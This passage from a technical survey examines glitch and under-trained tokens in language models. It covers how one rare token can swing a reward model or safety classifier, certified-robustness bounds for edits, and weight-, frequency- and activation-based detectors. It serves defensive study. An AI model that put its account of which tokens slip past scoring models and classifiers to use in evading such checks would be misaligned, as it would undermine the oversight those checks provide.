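Now suppose that u ignores its context, so that each occurrence lowers the reward by 8 whatever the other tokens are. Leaving out the small effects of common tokens and drawing all 50,000 tokens with equal probability, the decomposition is

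- a constant of 1.984
- 0.00016 for each position with a common token
- −7.99984 for each position with u

These add up to 2 for a text of 100 common tokens and to −6 if one of them is u. No component involves two positions, so the function has degree one, the lowest a non-constant function can have. A function of this degree can still change by any amount when one token changes, and in this sense the failure is sharp without being high-frequency.

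Context can raise the degree to two or more, for example if u does damage only directly after a certain word. If the reward stays at −6 however many times u appears, all 100 positions interact and the degree is 100. Even then, the degree-one components account for 99.9% of the variance, because two copies of u rarely occur in the same random text. The weight at each degree is therefore more informative than the degree itself.

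The last two measures are related by an identity that Hahn and Rofin use, in which average sensitivity equals the sum, over all degrees, of the degree times the squared weight at that degree. In the example, each position's component has a variance of 0.00128, the same amount that u added to the average squared change.

### Transformers and sensitive functions

Several studies have found that transformers favour functions of low sensitivity. Bhattamishra and colleagues gave transformers and LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, random weights and measured the sensitivity of the resulting functions, mostly on 20-bit strings. The transformers' functions were less sensitive on average, especially when the weights came from a wide range. They were still much less sensitive after both types of network had been trained to fit 1,000 randomly labelled 40-bit strings without error. On functions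 that depend on only a few bits, transformers also learned almost perfectly with 10% of the training labels wrong, whereas the LSTMs memorized the errors.

Hahn and Rofin explain this preference by the shape of the training loss. They prove that if a transformer computes a very sensitive function on long inputs, tiny random changes to its weights alter its output substantially. Training is unlikely to find such an isolated solution or to stay close enough to it. For outputs between −1 and 1, the expected squared change has a lower bound of roughly

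average sensitivity / 2n

for long inputs, provided the network is wide compared with its depth. For PARITY the bound is one half, and for FIRST it approaches zero as the input grows. In experiments with 4 to 30 bits, the loss around trained solutions became steadily steeper with length for PARITY. For three less sensitive functions, including FIRST, it was orders of magnitude flatter and changed little.

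These results don't protect a reward model from u, because the theorem's penalty applies to high average sensitivity and a one-token failure has average sensitivity close to zero. The bound for OR is also practically zero, although changing a single bit can reverse its output. Applying these results to glitch tokens is an inference, since the theorems concern binary strings and no one in this line of work tested rare vocabulary entries.

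*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that if ε in the normalization layers is above zero, the effect of one flipped bit on the final output shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the input length. This suggests that long responses dilute the effect of a single token, but the bound is too loose to guarantee it for any text a person could write. It contains a factor of up to (1 + 1/√ε)^(2L) for a network with L layers, which is about 10¹⁹² when ε = 10⁻⁶ and L = 32.

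For ε = 0, Kövér and colleagues show that almost every transformer has some inputs on which no single flip matters, once the inputs are long enough. FIRST has no such inputs, so such a transformer must eventually fail at it, yet their models learned it reliably at moderate lengths. A transformer that is stable on some texts can still be unstable on others.

### Certificates for edit distance

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change up to a given size can reverse a classifier's decision. If the Lipschitz constant G is known, the certified number of edits is the margin of the decision divided by G, rounded down. In the example, the reward is 2 and G is 0.5, so the reward is guaranteed to stay at or above zero for up to 4 edits. With u in the vocabulary, G is 8 and the guarantee covers no edits.

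The difficulty is finding G without trying every possible edit. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, derive an upper bound for convolutional classifiers that read text character by character. They extend edit distance to sequences of vectors: a replacement costs the distance between the two rows, and an insertion or deletion costs the length of the row. Their bound on G is a product of one factor for the output layer, one for each convolutional layer, and

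M(E) = the larger of the longest row and the largest distance between two rows

A single unusually long row therefore loosens every certificate. With common rows of length 1 at right angles, M(E) is 1.41. A row of length 20 raises it to 20.02, which makes the bound on G 14 times larger, even if the token has no effect on the score. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also give a local version that measures distances only from the characters in the given text. It doesn't help here, because it still includes the distance to the longest row in the vocabulary, whose token an attacker could insert.

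A near-zero row leaves M(E) at 1.41, so the embedding factor does not detect it. Inserting such a row can still do harm because it separates its neighbours. For example, if the score is the sum of the positive outputs of a width-2 filter with weights 1 and −1, then (1, 1) scores 1 and (1, 0, 1) scores 2, even though the inserted zero has no length and so counts as a change of size zero.

The proof overlooks this effect in its step for convolutional layers, so the published bound can be too low for insertions and deletions when filters are wide, though it holds for replacements. For example, suppose a filter has 20 weights that alternate between 1 and −1, and the rows of a long text alternate in the same way. Repeating one character in the middle changes the score by 90, but the bound is only 40.

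Useful certificates also require special training. Abad Rocamora and colleagues divide each layer by its own factor, which keeps the calculated constant at 1 or below. In a classifier built this way, an outsized row would shrink all the others, and probably the margins too. On AG-News, a dataset of news articles, their best model classified 74.8% of texts correctly and had certificates for 38.8% at one character edit and 13.9% at two. An ordinarily trained model for film reviews reached 87.2% accuracy, but its constant was 129 and it had no certificates.

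Reward models and most current safety classifiers are transformers, which this method does not cover. Abad Rocamora and colleagues name the tokenizer as an obstacle because a character edit may change several tokens. They also name self-attention because its slope has no upper limit over all inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on certified networks, still describes their work as a first step for text.

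Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with an enforced limit on the slope in vector space. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. To match the unconstrained model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. The values inside that network stayed small in practice, so the bound is a poor guide to its actual behaviour, but a certificate can only be based on the bound.

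Another kind of certificate makes no assumptions about embeddings. *AdaptDel* (2025) belongs to a family of methods that randomly delete tokens from many copies of a text, classify each copy and combine the results. If each token has a 90% chance of deletion, an inserted u is missing from 90% of the copies, and those copies follow the same distribution as copies of the original text. The insertion can therefore change the share of copies in any class by at most 10 percentage points, for any token row and any classifier.

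Methods of this kind can reduce accuracy. Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied an earlier one, with 90% deletion, to their own models. Accuracy on AG-News fell from 74.8% to 48.2%, and only 4.6% of texts had certificates at one edit. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 70% to 59%, but the share with certificates rose from 14.6% to 22.4%. The researchers had not trained these models on shortened texts, which may explain part of the loss. At that deletion rate, a reward model would have to score responses with nine tenths of their tokens missing.

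## Finding under-trained tokens from weights and frequencies

A model's weights show fairly well which tokens its training text lacked. The embedding row of an absent token has usually shrunk almost to zero or kept its starting length, and its output row points in nearly the same direction as those of other absent tokens. Land and Bartolo built a screening method on these two signs that does not require the training text, which few developers publish. Later studies mostly extend this method or compare their own methods with it.

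### The method of Land and Bartolo

The method first checks the tokenizer for unreachable tokens, using a round-trip test, and for tokens that hold only part of a character's UTF-8 bytes. Land and Bartolo drop both groups because they cannot automatically generate test prompts for them. Unreachable tokens hardly matter to a scoring model that receives ordinary text, but partial characters can, because many tokenizers fall back on them for rare emoji and scripts. They are therefore worth keeping in the ranking when screening a scoring model.

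The ranking uses an indicator computed from the weights. In an untied model, which has separate input and output matrices, the indicator for token i is the length (norm) of its embedding row e_i:

length(i) = ‖e_i‖

The shortest rows are the most suspicious. In a tied model, training keeps changing the shared row from the output side, so its length is a poor guide. Land and Bartolo instead take a set R of tokens that are almost certainly untrained, average their output rows, and compare the direction of every other output row w_i with this average:

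u = (1/|R|) × Σ w_j, summed over the tokens j in R

distance(i) = 1 − (w_i · u) / (‖w_i‖ × ‖u‖)

This cosine distance is 0 for a row that points along u, 1 for a row at right angles to u, and 2 for a row in the opposite direction. With u = (1, 0), the row (3, 0.3) has a distance of 0.005 and the row (0.5, 2) has a distance of 0.76. The first row would be a suspect even though it is longer.

The set R, which has to be chosen by hand for each model, can consist of reserved tokens, rows beyond the end of the vocabulary, or bytes that valid text cannot contain. Developers who train their own model can add reference tokens before training. *MUTANT* (2025), a recipe for multilingual tokenizers, added a few dummy tokens that never occurred in the training data, averaged their rows and listed the tokens closest to that average.

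Finally, Land and Bartolo prompt the model with the 2% most suspicious tokens. One prompt describes a device that repeats its input and gives about twenty identical examples. Another is written as an assistant's explanation of what the token means, and a third repeats the token several times. The model writes three tokens after each prompt. If the tested token's probability stays below 1% throughout, Land and Bartolo count it as confirmed under-trained.

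### Accuracy

The best test of the ranking is on OLMo v1.7 7B, because its developers could supply the number of times each token occurred in training. All the indicators correlated strongly with these counts across ten orders of magnitude, so they order common tokens as well as rare ones. Land and Bartolo also ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens, which shows what the 2% cut-off misses:

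| Length of embedding row | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest 993 | 175 | 818 |
| Other 48,582 | 16 | 48,566 |

The recall, or the share of all confirmed tokens that the cut-off captures, is 175/191 = 91.6%. The precision, or the share of flagged tokens that the prompts confirm, is 175/993 = 17.6%. (In their overview of all models, Land and Bartolo give 178 instead of 175, which matches the result of another of their indicators.)

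The precision is 17.6%, and even a perfect ranking could reach only 191/993 = 19.2% at this cut-off. Flagged tokens are about 46 times as likely to be confirmed as tokens picked at random, which have a 0.39% chance. There were no false positives among the very shortest rows. In most models, a histogram of the indicator has a separate peak near zero, and the dip beside that peak may be a better cut-off than a fixed 2%.

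Both percentages treat the prompting test as ground truth. They measure how well row length predicts that a language model cannot produce a token, not how well it predicts a wrong reward.

The number of confirmed tokens varies widely between models:

| Model | Tied | Tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | yes | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | no | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
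| Llama 2 7B | no | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | no | 637 | 53 | 0.17% |
| Llama 3 8B | no | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | no | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.6% |
| Command R+ | yes | 5,012 | 75 | 0.03% |
| Gemma 2B | yes | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Gemma 7B | yes | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |

Land and Bartolo report that under-trained tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which also tests spelling and character counts, labels 12% to 20% of each vocabulary as glitch tokens.

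In Qwen1.5 32B, the prompts confirmed that 83% of the tested tokens were under-trained. With a rate this high, there are probably more beyond the cut-off, so the recall measured on OLMo may not hold for this model. The two Gemma models share a vocabulary, but the smaller one has four times as many confirmed tokens, so a list made for one size of a model may not apply to another.

More expensive searches improve on these indicators only moderately. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, look for tokens that make the model uncertain about what comes next, measured by the entropy of its predictions:

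H(t) = −Σ P(v | t) × log P(v | t), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary

The search starts from one token, uses the gradient of H to estimate the entropy of its 32 nearest neighbours, tests the eight with the highest estimates, and continues from the one with the highest actual entropy. Across ten models, an average of 612 of the first 1,000 tokens tested were glitch tokens. This was 10.5% more than earlier methods, including Land and Bartolo's, found. A reward model doesn't output next-token probabilities, so this search would have to run on the backbone.

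### When the indicators mislead

A near-zero length indicates an absent token only if weight decay has shrunk the row. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to use the output rows instead, and the same is probably necessary for OLMo 2. Land and Bartolo found that length was still a good predictor in GPT-NeoX and Pythia, where absent tokens keep low but non-zero lengths.

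Even with decay, length may reveal only the tokens that never occurred. In 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, which shares its tokenizer with GPT-5. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, plotted the lengths of the gpt-oss embedding rows and found about 936 tokens in a separate group around a length of 2. These were reserved tokens, unused bytes and one strange byte sequence. Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites, which are typical glitch tokens, had some of the longest rows, at about 200.

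Finke asked several OpenAI models to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest rows. The models failed on many of them but recognised others reliably, which suggests that those had occurred in training at least a few times. Finke does not know why the rows are so long. A commenter on the post pointed out that many factors affect row length, and that explaining the short rows by weight decay requires assumptions about OpenAI's training that the published information may not support. A search for short rows would miss these long-row tokens.

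*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports a similar problem in GPT-2, where many of the longest rows of the output matrix belong to low-frequency tokens, including glitch tokens.

The distance from the centre of the embedding space, where researchers first noticed glitch tokens, is no more dependable. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, measured it in three models:

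| Model | Token | Distance from the centre | Average for all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | " TheNitrome" | 1.54 | 3.39 |
| GPT-2 XL | " TheNitrome" | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| GPT-J | " SolidGoldMagikarp" | 0.063 | 1.00 |

In GPT-2 small and GPT-J, the glitch tokens were the closest to the centre of the embedding space, but in GPT-2 XL they were among the farthest from it. GPT-J does not tie its input and output embeddings, so its absent tokens probably have near-zero rows, and the centre is probably near zero too. Both GPT-2 models tie their embeddings, and their absent tokens form a tight group that may be closer to the centre or farther from it than the average token. Measuring cosine distance to known unused tokens finds this group wherever it is.

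Cosine distance has its own weaknesses. In Gemma, all the rows have a large component in common. Suppose that this shared part has length 3 and the individual part of each row has length 1, at right angles to the shared part and to every other individual part. Two unrelated rows then have a cosine of 9/10 and a distance of only 0.1. Land and Bartolo tried two corrections, one that subtracts the average row,

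w_i − (1/N) × Σ w_j, summed over all N tokens j

and one that removes the strongest direction p (the first principal component, a vector of length 1):

w_i − (p · w_i) × p

In Gemma 2B, subtracting the average raised the number of confirmed tokens from 3,161 to 3,310, while removing the strongest direction lowered it to 2,889. In Gemma 7B, all three versions found about 800. Neither correction was consistently better across the seven models compared. A shared component makes all the distances more similar but can leave their order much the same, and the ranking depends only on that order.

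GPT-J and Phi-2 add a separate learned bias to each token's raw output value. This bias can make a token improbable even if its output row doesn't change, so Land and Bartolo rely on the embedding rows of these models.

Control tokens that appear only in the input, such as start-of-text markers, cause false alarms. Their embedding rows are well trained, but their output rows look untrained and they fail the repetition prompts. A reward model uses only the embedding row, so of the three tests, only the one based on embedding length classifies these tokens correctly.

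### Clusters and strong directions

Since absent tokens have similar rows, one can also look for groups without choosing a reference set. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, call their version of this GlitchHunter. They link each token to its 50 nearest neighbours and give each link the weight

weight(i, j) = exp(−max(0, d(i, j) − ρ_i) / σ_i)

where d is the distance between the two rows, ρ_i is the distance from token i to its nearest neighbour, and σ_i is a scale chosen so that the weights of the 50 links add up to log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6. This adjusts for the fact that some regions of the space are much more crowded than others. A clustering algorithm then divides the network into groups. GlitchHunter tests 5% of the tokens in each group on the model, discards groups whose samples contain no glitch tokens, and repeats the process on the remaining tokens until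 nothing changes.

On eight models, GlitchHunter had an average precision of 99.4% and a recall of 63.2%, and used about a quarter as many prompt tokens as testing the whole vocabulary. Li and colleagues' baseline, which took the cluster nearest the centre of the embedding space, had a precision of 30.1% and a recall of 24.4%. This is further evidence that the early observation about the centre does not generalise. GlitchHunter's recall can't be compared with the 91.6% for OLMo, because Li and colleagues count a token as a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or state its length.

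Another approach analyses the whole output matrix at once. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, uses singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as W = U S Vᵀ. The columns of V are directions at right angles to one another, the singular values S_k measure the strength of each direction, and U shows how much each token contributes to it. The score of token i is

WPS(i) = Σ S_k × |U_ik|, summed over all directions k

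Tokens more than two standard deviations below the average are candidates. Miyashita found 9,819 in gpt-oss-120b (4.9% of the vocabulary), 5,543 in Gemma 2 2B (2.2%) and 5,885 in Qwen2.5 1.5B (3.9%). Miyashita did not check these candidates by prompting the models, so the method's precision and recall are unknown.

The score is less novel than it looks, because a low score mostly indicates a short output row. S_k × U_ik equals w_i · v_k, the coordinate of the output row along direction k, so the score is the sum of the absolute values of the row's coordinates. For rows of d numbers, this sum always lies between ‖w_i‖ and √d × ‖w_i‖. The score is useful in gpt-oss, where the reserved tokens score about 0.63 and many of the Chinese lottery phrases about 0.87, against an average of 9.95. Finke's spam tokens have long embedding rows, but many can be identified by their short output rows. The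 same score would probably miss many rare tokens in GPT-2, because their output rows are long.

Miyashita also lists the tokens that contribute most to each strong direction. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, some lists contained words that Miyashita judged unfit to print and attributed to over-representation in the training text. Unlike an under-trained token, an over-represented token has a well-trained row, so neither a length nor a cosine screen should flag it. A reward model may still score it badly because of what the backbone learned about it.

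However, a strong direction does not prove that its tokens were frequent. If m rows of length ℓ point the same way, the largest singular value is at least ℓ√m, so 3,000 untrained rows of length 1 are enough to produce a value of about 55. In Gemma 2 2B, the tokens along the strongest direction are English words in an old spelling with the long s (ſ), and their rows are almost parallel, with an average cosine of 0.88. Miyashita takes this as a sign that the training data included many digitised old books. But Land and Bartolo had found many long-s tokens in the first Gemma models to be under-trained, and under-training produces nearly parallel rows.

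The same doubt applies to the clusters of Korean characters in Qwen2.5, since Land and Bartolo found under-trained Korean characters in an earlier Qwen model. It applies less to the offensive words, whose rows have an average cosine below 0.20.

### Applying the indicators to a scoring model

Because a reward model has no output matrix, some indicators are not available from its own weights:

| Scoring model | Length of embedding rows | Cosine distance of output rows |
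|---|---|---|
| Reward model, untied backbone | available | only from the original backbone |
| Reward model, tied backbone | available, but a poor guide | available from the embedding table |
| Classifier that answers "safe" or "unsafe" | available, but a poor guide if tied | available |

If the original backbone is public, one can compute every indicator on it and use the resulting token list for the reward model or classifier, provided the developers did not renumber the tokens. The repetition prompts also have to be run on the backbone.

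The backbone is the better place to measure row length, because even one occurrence of a token in the fine-tuning data can lengthen its untrained row. Adam's running averages of the gradient and of its square usually have decay factors of 0.9 and 0.999. After a single occurrence, the first average fades within a few dozen steps while the second barely changes, so each number in the row moves by up to about 1/√(1 − 0.999) ≈ 32 times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and 4,096 numbers per row, the row moves by up to 0.02. One occurrence can make a row that started at a length of 3.4 × 10⁻¹², as in OLMoE, several billion times longer, so a search for near-zero rows in the finished reward model would miss it.

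Comparing the embedding tables before and after fine-tuning can reveal which tokens occurred in the fine-tuning data, even if the developers keep the data secret. In a fully fine-tuned reward model, weight decay scales every row by the same factor, and the row of a token that never occurred changes in no other way. Any other change means that the token received a gradient. This follows from the optimizer's arithmetic, not from an experiment. The comparison fails if the developers froze the embedding table, and rounding in the saved weights can hide small changes. It also fails for a classifier that answers in words and uses the same table for input and output, because the output side then gives every row a gradient.

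The closest thing to a published measurement of how far fine-tuning moves these rows is Miyashita's comparison of the output matrices of two base models with those of their chat versions. In Gemma 2 2B, the 30 strongest directions had the same leading tokens in both versions, and the average cosine among those tokens changed by less than 0.003. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the leading tokens of several directions changed from brackets and punctuation in the base model to Turkish, Korean and English words in the chat version.

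The Qwen result could occur even if the rows moved only a little. Many of the matrix's singular values are close together, so a small change to the matrix can mix the directions. The sign of each direction is also arbitrary, so a list of the highest contributions can switch to the opposite end of the same direction. The distance between each token's old and new rows would measure the movement more directly.

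### Counting tokens in the fine-tuning data

The weight indicators cannot find tokens in the fine-tuning gap, such as a Finnish verb missing from English preference data. Finding these tokens requires counting how often each vocabulary entry occurs in the fine-tuning data.

Williams and Aletras (2023), in *Vocabulary-level Memory Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, made such counts for GLUE, a set of nine English language-understanding tasks that researchers often use to fine-tune small classifiers. They wanted to save memory by leaving unused embedding rows out of training. With GPT-2's vocabulary, six of the nine datasets used no more than half of the tokens. RoBERTa uses nearly the same vocabulary, and DeBERTaV3 has one about the size of Llama 3's:

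| Dataset | Examples, all splits | Unused by RoBERTa (50,265 tokens) | Unused by DeBERTaV3 (128,100 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 852 | 96.0% | 98.6% |
| CoLA | 10,657 | 86.1% | 95.0% |
| SST-2 | 70,042 | 68.6% | 87.5% |
| MNLI | 431,992 | 14.8% | 44.3% |
| QQP | 795,241 | 5.9% | 28.5% |

SST-2, in which the model judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, is the closest of these to a scoring task. About 112,000 of DeBERTaV3's tokens appear in none of its examples. Preference datasets contain longer texts, so they should cover more of the vocabulary for the same number of examples. But an English preference dataset with tens of thousands of comparisons probably still misses a large part of a modern multilingual vocabulary. In XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model with 250,002 tokens, an average of 93.1% of the tokens went unused across the nine tasks.

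These numbers also show why a count of zero is a weak warning by itself. Williams and Aletras's classifiers reached normal accuracy with most of their vocabulary unused, although their test data would rarely have contained a missing token. A list of 112,000 tokens is too long to be useful, but the weight indicators narrow the search to a few hundred or a few thousand. Tokens are most suspicious when the indicators flag them and they never occur in the fine-tuning data. For tokens that are merely absent from that data, it makes more sense to test a random sample or to add text in the languages the model will have to score.

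Token counts can also correct lists of glitch tokens compiled from model behaviour. Li and colleagues searched for their glitch tokens in three fine-tuning datasets of instructions and conversations. On average, the tokens made up 3.4% of the text in Alpaca and a little over 2% in two versions of ShareGPT. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the share in Alpaca was 4.2%. These tokens are far too common to be absent from training. One of them is "hierarchy", which GPT-3.5 misspelled when asked to write it letter by letter. A reward model fine-tuned on similar text would have been trained on many of these tokens, so there is little reason to expect a wrong score just because a token is on the list.

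The count has to use the scoring model's own tokenizer and chat format, because a missing space can change which tokens appear. It should also record how many separate texts contain each token, since a single repetitive document can produce a high count. Counting by label would also help, because if a token occurs only five times in the safety data, always in harmful texts, the classifier may learn to treat it as a sign of harm. Neither the weight indicators nor a total count would show this.

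When the backbone's pretraining data is unavailable, a public text collection can partly replace it. Williams and Aletras found nearly 200 GPT-2 tokens that never occur in English Wikipedia, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "PsyNetMessage". But absence from Wikipedia does not prove absence from the training data. The list also includes a long row of commas, which could occur in other kinds of text.

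Byte-pair encoding creates frequent tokens first, so the token's number can serve as a substitute that takes even less computation. *Measuring Affinity* reports a rank correlation of −0.725 between GPT-2's token numbers and the tokens' frequencies in 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText, so tokens with higher numbers tend to be rarer. However, the exceptions include many of the tokens that a screen should find. In the lists by Rumbelow and Watkins, "rawdownload" is number 30,905 of 50,257, and the control characters, which Land and Bartolo found to be untrained, have numbers around 200 because single bytes come first in the vocabulary.

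When a scoring model is available only as an online service, its tokenizer may be the only part outsiders can inspect. Land and Bartolo faced this problem with Anthropic's Claude 2, so they searched its published tokenizer for long tokens contained in even longer ones, such as "CandidateFaciNum" inside "iCandidateFaciNum". They confirmed by prompting that some of these caused errors in Claude 2.1. The same search would find candidates for a closed safety classifier, but the only way to check them would be to insert each one into ordinary text and compare the scores.

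## How language models behave on glitch tokens

The standard test for a glitch token is to ask a model to repeat it. In early 2023 Rumbelow and Watkins wrote twelve versions of this request and sent them to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. They set the temperature to zero, so the model should always have picked the most probable next token. The model repeated most tokens correctly. For glitch tokens, it often gave an evasive reply, such as "I can't hear you", or an unrelated word, such as "dog" for " DevOnline". It replied to "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk" and to "EStreamFrame" with "SpaceEngineers", which is itself a glitch token.

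The same prompt could produce different replies, even at temperature zero. For " guiActiveUn" the model wrote "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several continuations were almost equally probable, so tiny rounding errors decided between them. If two tokens have raw output values of 5.0001 and 5.0000, an error of 0.0002 can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply then depends on which token was chosen. If the guess is right, reward models should not have this problem, because an error of 0.0002 would change the reward by only that amount. A safety classifier would change its decision only on texts that score almost exactly at its threshold.

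The failures also changed over time. ChatGPT at first repeated " Smartstocks" as "Followers", and a couple of weeks later as "406". After that, it stopped at the opening quotation mark. By 14 February 2023, OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, but the older instruction-following model still behaved strangely.

### Symptoms in seven models

Li and colleagues ran their three tasks (repeating a token, spelling it and giving its length) on the whole vocabularies of seven models and found 7,895 tokens that failed at least one. Three of the researchers then sorted the wrong answers by hand into five symptoms. The percentages below are shares of the failures on the repetition task:

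| Symptom | Example | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | "wurden" → "werden" (Llama 2 13B Chat) | 1.9% | 27.3% |
| Refusal or stated inability | an offensive word (GPT-4) | 1.0% | 0% |
| Unrelated answer | " davidjl" → "justice" (GPT-3.5) | 0.8% | 15.5% |
| Repeats the request or asks for the string | "BundleOrNil" (GPT-3.5) | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| Random characters | "]!=" → "]=!=" (GPT-4) | 72.4% | 29.7% |

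Several of these failures have little to do with missing training data. "Wurden" is one of the most common German verb forms, and GPT-4 presumably declined to repeat the offensive word because of its safety training. Random characters appeared only in answers to strings without letters. The prompt puts each string between quotation marks, and a tokenizer may merge punctuation in the string with the adjacent quotation mark, so the model never receives the token being tested.

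Other failures fit the original idea of a glitch token much better. When Li and colleagues asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome, it answered correctly. When they deleted one space, the tokenizer produced the single token " TheNitrome", and the model wrote about curry dishes.

The lists of glitch tokens also differ between closely related models. Llama 2 7B Chat and 13B Chat have the same vocabulary but share only 1,070 glitch tokens, an overlap of 34%. The overlap is 42% between Llama 2 13B Chat and Vicuna 13B, another fine-tuned Llama model of the same size, and 65% between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A reward model's glitch tokens may therefore differ just as much from those of a chat model in the same family.

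### Activations inside the model

To find out where the failures arise, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (*GlitchProber*, 2024) recorded Llama 2 7B Chat's attention weights, which determine how much a position takes from each earlier token, and the values inside its MLPs, the small networks that follow attention in each layer. They compared the 6,425 tokens, out of 32,000, that the model failed to repeat with an equal number of normal tokens drawn at random.

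Attention weights and MLP values both differed between normal and glitch tokens. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the MLP values to two dimensions, the normal tokens clustered tightly, while the glitch tokens were widely scattered. In their example for Qwen-7B-Chat, the attention weights were mostly between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens and between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens. A weight near 1 means that a position takes almost all of its information from a single token. The difference was smaller in Mistral 7B Instruct, where typical weights were about 0.5 for normal tokens and 0.7 for glitch tokens.

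In Llama 2, the Wasserstein distance between the groups was largest in layers 19 to 31, close to the output. This distance is the smallest average amount by which one set of values must move to match the other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a small disturbance grows as it passes through the network. That would be a problem for a reward model, whose linear head reads the last layer. But the late layers also prepare the answer, and the groups are defined by whether that answer is right, so part of the gap may be a result of the wrong answer rather than its cause.

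The random comparison group is another weakness. Li and colleagues report that 46% of the glitch tokens in Llama 2 7B Chat contain characters outside the basic English set. Such tokens might cause unusual activations even when the model handles them well, so a fairer comparison would use normal tokens of the same kind and frequency. However, Zhang and colleagues provide some causal evidence. When they moved the MLP values of glitch tokens towards the normal range, five models could repeat about half of the tokens.

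They also built a detector from these values. It works in four steps:

1. Test a random 10% of the vocabulary with the repetition prompt and label each token as normal or glitch.
2. Compress the attention and MLP values for each of these tokens to 75 numbers and train a simple classifier, a support vector machine, on them.
3. Run the model once on each remaining token and classify it.
4. Repeat the repetition test on every token that the classifier flags, and keep only those that fail.

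Across five models, this method took 89 minutes on average, compared with almost 27 hours for testing every token. It found 64% of the glitch tokens. Its precision was necessarily 100%, because its last step confirms each token with the same test that defines a glitch token.

Zhang and colleagues also report the detector's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) with and without the last step. These scores imply that the classifier alone had a precision of about 31% to 52%, depending on the model. Glitch tokens made up 9% to 20% of the vocabularies, so flagged tokens were two to five times as likely to be glitch tokens as randomly chosen tokens were. The activations therefore carry information about the failure, though much less than one might conclude from the 100% figure. One could train the same detector on a reward model's activations, but the labels would have to come from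 unjustified changes in the model's score.

### Why the counts differ

For Llama 2 7B, the highest published count of glitch tokens is about 300 times the lowest. The table shows results for this model and for Llama 3 8B or its successor, Llama 3.1 8B:

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 or 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability below 1% on every prompt, most suspicious 2% only (Land and Bartolo) | 20 (0.06%) | 556 (0.4%) |
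| Never the most probable answer on three prompts, first 2,000 candidates only (Wu and colleagues) | 532 (1.7%) | 1,164 (0.9%) |
| Fails repetition, spelling or length (Li and colleagues) | about 2,300 (7%) | – |
| Fails one repetition prompt (Zhang and colleagues) | 6,425 (20%) | – |
| Fails one repetition prompt (Tang and colleagues) | – | 11,733 (9%) |
| Fails repetition, spelling or length (Tang and colleagues) | – | 22,026 (17%) |

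The figure of 2,300 is calculated from the recall that Li and colleagues report for their detector. The first two rows are minimum counts, because neither team tested the whole vocabulary.

Land and Bartolo's threshold is the strictest. If the tested token has a probability of 30% and a wrong token has 40%, the model gives the wrong answer, but Land and Bartolo would not count the tested token as under-trained. Wu and colleagues would count it if the model failed this way on all three of their prompts. They require three failures because a single prompt gives inconsistent results and false positives.

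The wording of the prompt has a large effect on how many glitch tokens are found. Li and colleagues set three tasks and still found far fewer glitch tokens in Llama 2 7B Chat than Zhang and colleagues did with repetition alone. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues supplied the opening words of the answer ("Of course! Here is the repeated string:") and added worked examples for strings without letters. Zhang and colleagues only asked the model to repeat the token and return it, so a chat model had more opportunities to write something else.

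Counting a token as a glitch token if it fails any task also inflates the total. Suppose a model handles a token normally but makes independent random errors on 5% of tasks. The token then has a 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% chance of failing at least one of three tasks, but only a 0.05³ ≈ 0.01% chance of failing all three. Real errors are not independent, since long and foreign strings are harder in every task, but random errors alone could produce a glitch-token rate in the range of the highest published rates.

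*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced GlitchQuiz, a set of tests that produces rates of about this size. *GlitchPatch* (Tang and colleagues) applied GlitchQuiz's repetition, spelling and length tasks to every token of ten models, requiring an exact match and allowing answers of up to 64 tokens. A 40-letter token spelled with hyphens can need 79, so some of the longest tokens may have failed for lack of space. The share of tokens that failed at least one task ranged from 11.9% in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.5% in Mistral 7B Instruct. In each model, 7% to 10% of the vocabulary failed the repetition task, which is still many times the 0.1% to 1% that strict tests typically confirm. The gap therefore comes mainly from using a single prompt with exact matching, and the extra tasks roughly double the count.

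Wu and colleagues search for tokens that make the next-token prediction uncertain, and their results show how far failures to repeat a token overlap with under-training. In Llama 2 7B Chat, 532 of the search's first 2,000 candidates were glitch tokens, compared with 186 of the 2,000 tokens with the shortest embedding rows. Many tokens that this model cannot repeat therefore do not have especially short rows. In Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, selecting by row length found slightly more glitch tokens than the search did, 1,893 against 1,839.

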